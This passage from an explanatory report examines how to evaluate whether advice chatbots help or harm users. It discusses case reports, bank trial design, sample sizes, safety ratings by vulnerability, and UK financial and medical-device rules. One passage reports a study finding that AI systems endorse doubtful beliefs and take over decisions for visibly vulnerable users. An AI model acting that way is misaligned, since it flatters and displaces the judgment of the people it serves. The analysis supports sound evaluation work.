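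He behaved more like the confident novice in the earlier example than like a vulnerable person who defers to a chatbot. He had no known psychiatric history, had studied nutrition at college and had designed the experiment himself. However, his very restricted diet had left him short of several vitamins, which may have made him more fragile physically. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticises a newspaper headline for sensationalising the case by blaming "dangerous ChatGPT advice".

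### Psychosis during heavy chatbot use

It is hard to establish from a case report what a chatbot contributed to a person's psychosis. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who became delusional while using a chatbot. She had no history of psychosis or mania, so a relapse is an unlikely explanation. But so many people use chatbots that some first episodes will coincide with heavy use by chance. Pierre and colleagues say it remains unclear how far such cases involve new illness or the worsening of existing problems.

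The other case had an obvious alternative cause. *Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a 41-year-old man whose psychotic symptoms were related to frequent use of AI at work. He had previously had psychosis brought on by anabolic steroids and cannabis, and according to the report's subtitle, his "artificial intelligence psychosis" occurred together with substance-induced psychosis. The chatbot may have shaped his beliefs without causing his psychosis.

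Court cases may eventually provide fuller records. OpenAI reports that a court has coordinated mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single California proceeding. Even complete chat logs would come from lawsuits by people who believe they or their relatives were harmed, so the logs could clarify what happened in each case but not how common such cases are.

### Do vulnerable people follow bad advice more often?

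To test the vulnerability claim, researchers would need to know how often vulnerable people and others follow wrong answers. Researchers can't work this out from reports of harm, because those also depend on how badly the wrong answers hurt people. Suppose vulnerable users and other users each receive 100,000 wrong answers. The vulnerable users follow 10% of them, and one in 100 of the answers they follow puts someone in hospital. The others follow 20%, but only one in 1,000 of those puts someone in hospital. Hospitals would see 100 vulnerable patients and 20 others, even though the vulnerable users were half as likely to follow a wrong answer.

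The Claude study is better evidence for the claim than the case reports because it compares vulnerable users with others. However, it supports a narrower conclusion, that visibly vulnerable people are more often in conversations where an AI endorses doubtful beliefs or takes over their decisions. The surveys show that many people with little access to professionals use AI, but the one survey that compared rates of acting on AI advice without checking it found this was more common among people who had an adviser.

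These sources also record harm much better than benefit. A man who asks a chatbot about chest pain and reaches hospital in time is unlikely to become the subject of a case report, and a user whose problem is solved has little reason to return and say so. The 22% of users who told Gallup that AI had helped them identify a problem earlier may include some such people, but the survey doesn't show whether it does. Without a faulty chatbot, someone who can't afford a doctor may have to guess, and none of these sources shows which leaves such people better off.

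## How to judge a deployed assistant by what happens to its users

To find out whether an assistant leaves people better off, an evaluator has to follow them from before they ask for advice until the consequences appear, and compare them with similar people who did not get the offer. Suppose a bank plans to give its customers a chatbot that advises on paying off debts, and worries most about those with almost no savings. It could evaluate the chatbot in seven steps:

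1. Choose the decision and the outcomes in advance. The decision here is how much to pay towards each debt. The main outcome could be the interest and charges a customer pays over the next six months, and serious harm could mean falling behind on rent or a mortgage.
2. Measure need, confidence and vulnerability before anyone sees advice. The bank can compare each customer's recent payments with the cheapest plan, ask how well they think they manage debt, and check how long their savings would last.
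3. Ask customers what they intend to pay next month.
4. Offer the chatbot to a randomly chosen half of them. The rest keep using whatever help they already have.
5. Record what everyone actually pays, using account records. Self-reports are a poor substitute, as the UK trial of personal advice showed.
6. Report take-up, the effect of the offer, and how often users followed right and wrong answers, separately for each group of customers.
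7. Keep measuring after release, since the model, the customers and their questions will change.

Asking customers what they intend to do separates influence from agreement, which simple counts of acceptance don't do, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025). But the question may change behaviour, because someone who has just written down a plan may cling to it or notice its faults. The bank could check this by asking only some customers, chosen at random.

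The bank should also keep vulnerability separate from need. The FCA's definition of vulnerability mixes the two, because it includes poor financial or digital literacy, according to Insurance Age's *FCA finds ineffective monitoring of outcomes for vulnerable customers*. Using that definition, the bank couldn't tell whether a chatbot that helped "vulnerable" customers had helped people without savings or only people who knew little about debt.

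To calculate how often users followed right and wrong answers, someone has to decide which answers were right. Ibrahim and colleagues propose looking at outcomes instead, and define over-reliance as relying on an LLM and not getting the result you wanted. They sensibly suggest waiting days or weeks before measuring the results of advice. But under their definition, a customer who followed a sound repayment plan and then lost their job could count as over-reliant. It would be better for debt advisers to grade a sample of the chatbot's answers without knowing what happened to the customers afterwards.

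### How many people the evaluation needs

Serious harm is rare, so a trial needs many people to detect it. The approximate number in each arm (those offered the chatbot and those not) is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates of harm without and with the offer. The 7.85 comes from the conventional choice of an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the trial's power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. If the rate of harm rises from 2% to 3%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.0001, or about 3,800 people per arm.

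If one customer in ten is vulnerable and the bank doesn't recruit them specially, it needs about 38,000 people per arm to include 3,800 vulnerable ones. With only 3,800 customers in each arm, about 380 would be vulnerable, and the bank would have about a 14% chance of detecting the rise among them. Analyzing all customers together would lower that chance. If the others also started at 2% and the chatbot did them no harm, the overall rate would rise only to 2.1%, and the bank would have about a 6% chance of detecting that, barely above the false-alarm rate.

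The table shows how the number of people needed changes with take-up and with what the bank is trying to detect. The figures include only vulnerable people, so a bank that didn't specifically recruit them would need ten times as many people in total.

| What the bank wants to detect | Vulnerable people needed |
|---|---|
| Serious harm rises from 2% to 3%, and everyone offered the chatbot uses it | 3,800 per arm |
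| The same rise among users, but only half use it | 13,800 per arm |
| The same rise among users, but only 17% use it, as at the Chinese hospital | 110,000 per arm |
| Serious harm rises from 0.2% to 0.3%, and everyone uses it | 39,000 per arm |
| Vulnerable people follow 40% of wrong answers and other people 30% | 350, plus 350 others |

The last row assumes that each person judges one wrong answer. The required sample is far smaller because following a wrong answer is much more common than coming to serious harm.

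The bank could also track a more common warning sign, such as a missed card payment. A rise from 10% to 15% is proportionally the same as one from 2% to 3%, but detecting it takes only about 680 people per arm. However, the warning sign may not reflect the harm that matters, just as better notes at Penda's clinics did not show that patients were better off.

Large AI companies have more than enough users for such trials, but they usually don't know which users are vulnerable or what happened to them after the conversation. A bank or hospital may have records of both.

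A trial can only detect harm if some people come to harm. With 3,800 vulnerable people in the arm offered the chatbot, a rise from 2% to 3% means 38 more people behind on their rent or mortgage. Independent monitors should check the results during the trial and be able to stop it. Each check needs a stricter threshold because repeated checks produce more false alarms. Releasing the chatbot to everyone without a trial would expose many more people to possible harm, and the bank might never learn that the chatbot had hurt them.

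### Rating answers with the user in mind

Advice to put spare cash into shares may be fine for someone with a secure job but risky for someone who might need the money next month. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much safety ratings change when the evaluator knows who is asking. They collected about 2,700 Reddit posts, used an LLM to turn them into general questions about health and money, and put the questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People who said they had professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness.

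Another LLM, OpenAI's o3, then rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once for a particular client. The answers averaged about 5, or "safe", for a generic user. The same answers averaged about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable clients and scored 5 to 6 for clients with low vulnerability. The pattern was similar for all three models and for both health and money.

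Part of this drop occurs because the ratings account for the severity of harm as well as its likelihood, and almost any financial mistake is more severe for someone already in debt. In the formula for benefit, L goes up even though the chatbot's answer stays the same. A developer needs to know this, but a low rating doesn't show that the person would have been better off without the chatbot. Kempermann and colleagues did not check the LLM's ratings against those of human experts, so the direction of the difference is more believable than its size.

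The researchers tested whether users could solve the problem by describing their circumstances, adding one, three or five facts about the client to each question. With more facts, ratings for highly vulnerable clients rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating the judge gave without a profile. It made no clear difference whether the facts were those professionals considered most relevant or those users said they were most likely to mention, since the two lists were very similar.

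The vague messages that Choukhmane and colleagues collected suggest that real users may reveal less than they say they would. The bank has an advantage because its graders can see a customer's income and debts even if the customer didn't mention them. Its own evaluation should therefore include ratings by debt advisers who know the customer's circumstances. The bank can use these ratings to estimate a and L for each group, and the trial to measure c, w and the final result.

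### Planting errors only where nobody can be hurt

In ordinary use, a chatbot tends to make mistakes on hard or badly described questions, and people may treat advice on those questions differently even when it is correct. To isolate how people respond to errors, researchers have to choose which answers will be wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend controlled studies in which researchers plant errors and compare how often people rely on an answer with how often such answers are correct.

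The bank should never do this in its live chatbot. It could instead invite customers with and without savings to advise an invented household, show them a mix of right and wrong answers, and explain all the errors before they leave. The British symptom trial showed that simulated users can't replace real ones. The bank should still apply the results cautiously, because people may check advice about an invented household less carefully than advice about their own rent.

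Graders who review real conversations will also find errors that the chatbot made on its own. If they find a dangerous one in time, they have to warn the customer, and then they cannot learn whether the customer would have followed the bad advice. Live records will therefore provide better evidence about minor errors than about dangerous ones.

After release, the bank could also look for signs that customers have stopped checking the assistant's answers. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking whether users open sources and ask follow-up questions. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) identifies five patterns of behaviour associated with measured over-reliance, as a first step towards detecting it in real time. The bank can use such signals without knowing which answers were wrong. But a customer who checks nothing may have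 received a simple, correct answer, so the bank should use the signals to decide which conversations to review and not count them as harm.

### What UK financial rules already require

The FCA's Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023, already requires financial firms to do some of this. Under the FCA Handbook's *PRIN 2A.9 Monitoring of consumer outcomes*, a firm must regularly monitor what happens to its retail customers. It must be able to tell whether its actions have harmed anyone and whether any group gets different outcomes from another with the same product, and it must act if one group does worse.

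The FCA's *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* (2025) found that most of the 29 firms it examined could not show they monitored outcomes effectively for vulnerable customers. In a wider survey of 725 firms, 79% frequently used complaints data, but only 29% used data on referrals to extra support and its take-up. Complaints are a poor way to find bad advice because customers who don't realise they received it won't complain.

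The regulator's own examples of good practice also include measures that are weak evidence of outcomes. The FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* (2026) praises a firm that introduced an in-app chat service and later added an AI chatbot, which directs customers to the right team and looks for keywords that suggest vulnerability. The average first response time fell from 22 hours to under two minutes. That is better service, but it doesn't show whether customers made better decisions. Another firm had too few vulnerable customers to separate those with health problems from those with money problems, so it combined all of them into one figure.

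The rule also requires less than a randomised trial, because it compares groups of customers with each other but not with similar people who lack the product. Suppose 10% of customers without savings miss a payment, and a chatbot cuts that to 8%, while the rate among other customers stays at 2%. A firm that looked only at the remaining six-point gap might withdraw a chatbot that was helping.

General-purpose chatbots are currently outside these rules, so a bank's debt chatbot is subject to duties that don't apply to ChatGPT when it answers the same question. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the FCA considers general-purpose chatbots beyond its remit, although it would probably regulate a tool built specifically for financial advice. The Mills Review, which the FCA published in July 2026, recommended that the regulator study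 the effects of general-purpose chatbots within three to six months, according to Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026).

### Monitoring medical devices after sale

Makers of medical devices in Great Britain have had stricter duties since June 2025. Medical Device Network reports that they must collect and assess data on safety and performance in real use, and report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) within 15 days instead of 30. NHS guidance for developers warns that failing to monitor a device can lead to six months in prison or an unlimited fine. The NHS's *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies (real-world monitoring)* advises hospitals and clinics to check continuously for model drift, a change in a model's performance over time.

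There is a strong case for monitoring AI devices after sale. The *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, from a UK programme for testing them, concludes that controlled tests alone don't adequately reproduce performance in real use. But incident reports have a serious weakness when the product is advice, because someone has to connect the harm with the device. That is much harder when a patient stays at home because of a reassuring answer than when a pump fails. Like case reports, incident reports also can't show how common the harm is.

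These duties also depend on what the maker intends a product to do. Software intended for diagnosis or treatment is generally a medical device, but a general chatbot usually isn't, even if people ask it about chest pain.

### When to encourage people to follow advice

If an evaluation finds that people ignore good advice, the obvious response is to encourage them to follow it. A banker's name on the advice, or coaching like Penda's, can do this, but may spread errors too. If encouragement raises both c and w by the same amount, a user benefits only when:

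a > L ÷ (G + L)

This threshold is 33% for the confident novice in the earlier example and 83% for both the expert and the deferential novice. The table shows how much each user's benefit changes if encouragement raises both rates by five percentage points.

| User | 90% of answers right | 80% of answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Confident expert | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Confident novice | +8.5 | +7 |
| Deferential novice with no savings | +4 | −2 |

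Confident novices gain from encouragement at either level of accuracy, so the bank could aim it at customers who manage debt badly and have savings to fall back on. For those without savings, the bank should first make sure that the chatbot is accurate enough on the questions they ask.

### Warnings that help and warnings that deter

Warnings have the opposite drawback. EconoTimes reports that Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, has asked AI companies for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial answers. If people heed a disclaimer that appears on every answer, they will follow fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones, and some may not use the chatbot at all.

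Warnings help most when they appear on the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose the deferential novice gets 100 answers, of which 80 are right. Without warnings, the benefit per answer is −38. If the chatbot marks 20 answers as uncertain, including 10 of the 20 wrong ones, and the novice ignores every marked answer, the benefit rises to +38. Marking 20 answers at random would raise it only to about −30.

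Even well-placed warnings can make some people worse off. The same marks would lower the confident novice's benefit from 28 to 26, because this user would lose more from ignoring right answers than from following wrong ones. A bank could reduce this harm by marking only answers where a mistake would be serious for that customer.

There is little evidence on how well warnings work in practice. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend disclaimers, extra clicks at important moments and clear statements of uncertainty, but don't estimate their effects. They also note that LLMs can't yet reliably express uncertainty, which well-placed warnings depend on. People did worse in the Kenyan business experiment despite a general warning, and in the fund experiment despite a disclosed conflict of interest.

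Under the Consumer Duty, the FCA expects firms to include "appropriate friction" where it reduces the risk of harm, but also to spare customers unreasonable barriers. A bank can test which of these a chatbot warning is by showing it to a random half of users and checking whether those who would have gained from the advice are less likely to follow it than similar users who don't see the warning.

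### Will better models make this unnecessary?

Better models would greatly reduce some of the harm. If the share of right answers rose from 90% to 99%, the deferential novice's benefit would increase from 76 to about 179. The confident novice's benefit would increase only from 34 to about 39, because this novice follows just one answer in five.

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that over-reliance will remain a concern because more capable systems make mistakes that are more convincing and harder to detect. People may also start to trust a better model with larger decisions, which would raise L. Still, if a model improves enough, its total harm can fall even when people never question it. Finding out whether it has fallen requires measuring both how much the model has improved and how much people rely on it.

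Increases in serious harm become harder to detect as assistants improve. If better answers reduced serious harm to a tenth of its earlier rate, the bank would need about ten times as many people to detect the same proportional increase. A trial large enough for an older model could then miss a problem with its successor. But there would also be less harm to find, so for low-stakes advice the bank might reasonably decide that a large trial was no longer worth the cost.

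### Are users responsible for their own choices?

Adults are entitled to take risks, and a company can't prevent every bad decision. Under the FCA Handbook, a firm that finds one group of customers doing worse doesn't have to remove the effects of a product's inherent risks if it reasonably believed that customers understood and accepted those risks.

However, many people don't understand the risk of relying on a chatbot. EconoTimes reports that an April 2026 survey asked 5,026 financial consumers about someone who got investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool. Only 40% correctly said that the person would have no formal recourse. People who wrongly believe they have some protection haven't knowingly accepted the risk of going without it.

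Whether an assistant helps is also a separate question from who is responsible for the outcome. A bank could hold customers fully responsible for their debts and still want to know whether its chatbot caused some of them to miss rent payments. Publishing the results would let customers make a better-informed choice about whether to use it. The objection doesn't apply to patients whose clinician follows wrong AI advice, because those patients never chose to rely on it.

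### Does measuring vulnerability invade privacy?

A company that knows which customers are ill, in debt or bereaved could exploit them. In the UK debt experiment, the people who knew least about finance offered to pay the most for advice, so a list of such customers would be valuable to a dishonest seller. MorganAsh's *Inside FCA Podcast*, a vendor's account of an episode of the regulator's podcast, notes that firms collecting data on protected characteristics must comply with the Equality Act 2010 and the Data Protection Act 2018.

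The bank doesn't need to collect this information from every customer. It could recruit about 7,600 vulnerable volunteers for the two arms instead of questioning 76,000 customers to find them. Independent researchers could hold the answers, link them to payment records and give the bank only group totals. This would keep the most detailed information away from the bank's sales staff, but it would not meet the bank's separate duty to monitor outcomes after release.

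Volunteers may differ from the people who most need protection, since someone in a crisis is unlikely to fill in a questionnaire about it. Kempermann and colleagues see similar limits in asking users to donate their conversations. They suggest that the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives vetted researchers access to data from the largest online platforms, could provide a fuller picture of any chatbot it covers. The data would include people who never volunteered, which would reduce the bias but intrude more on privacy.
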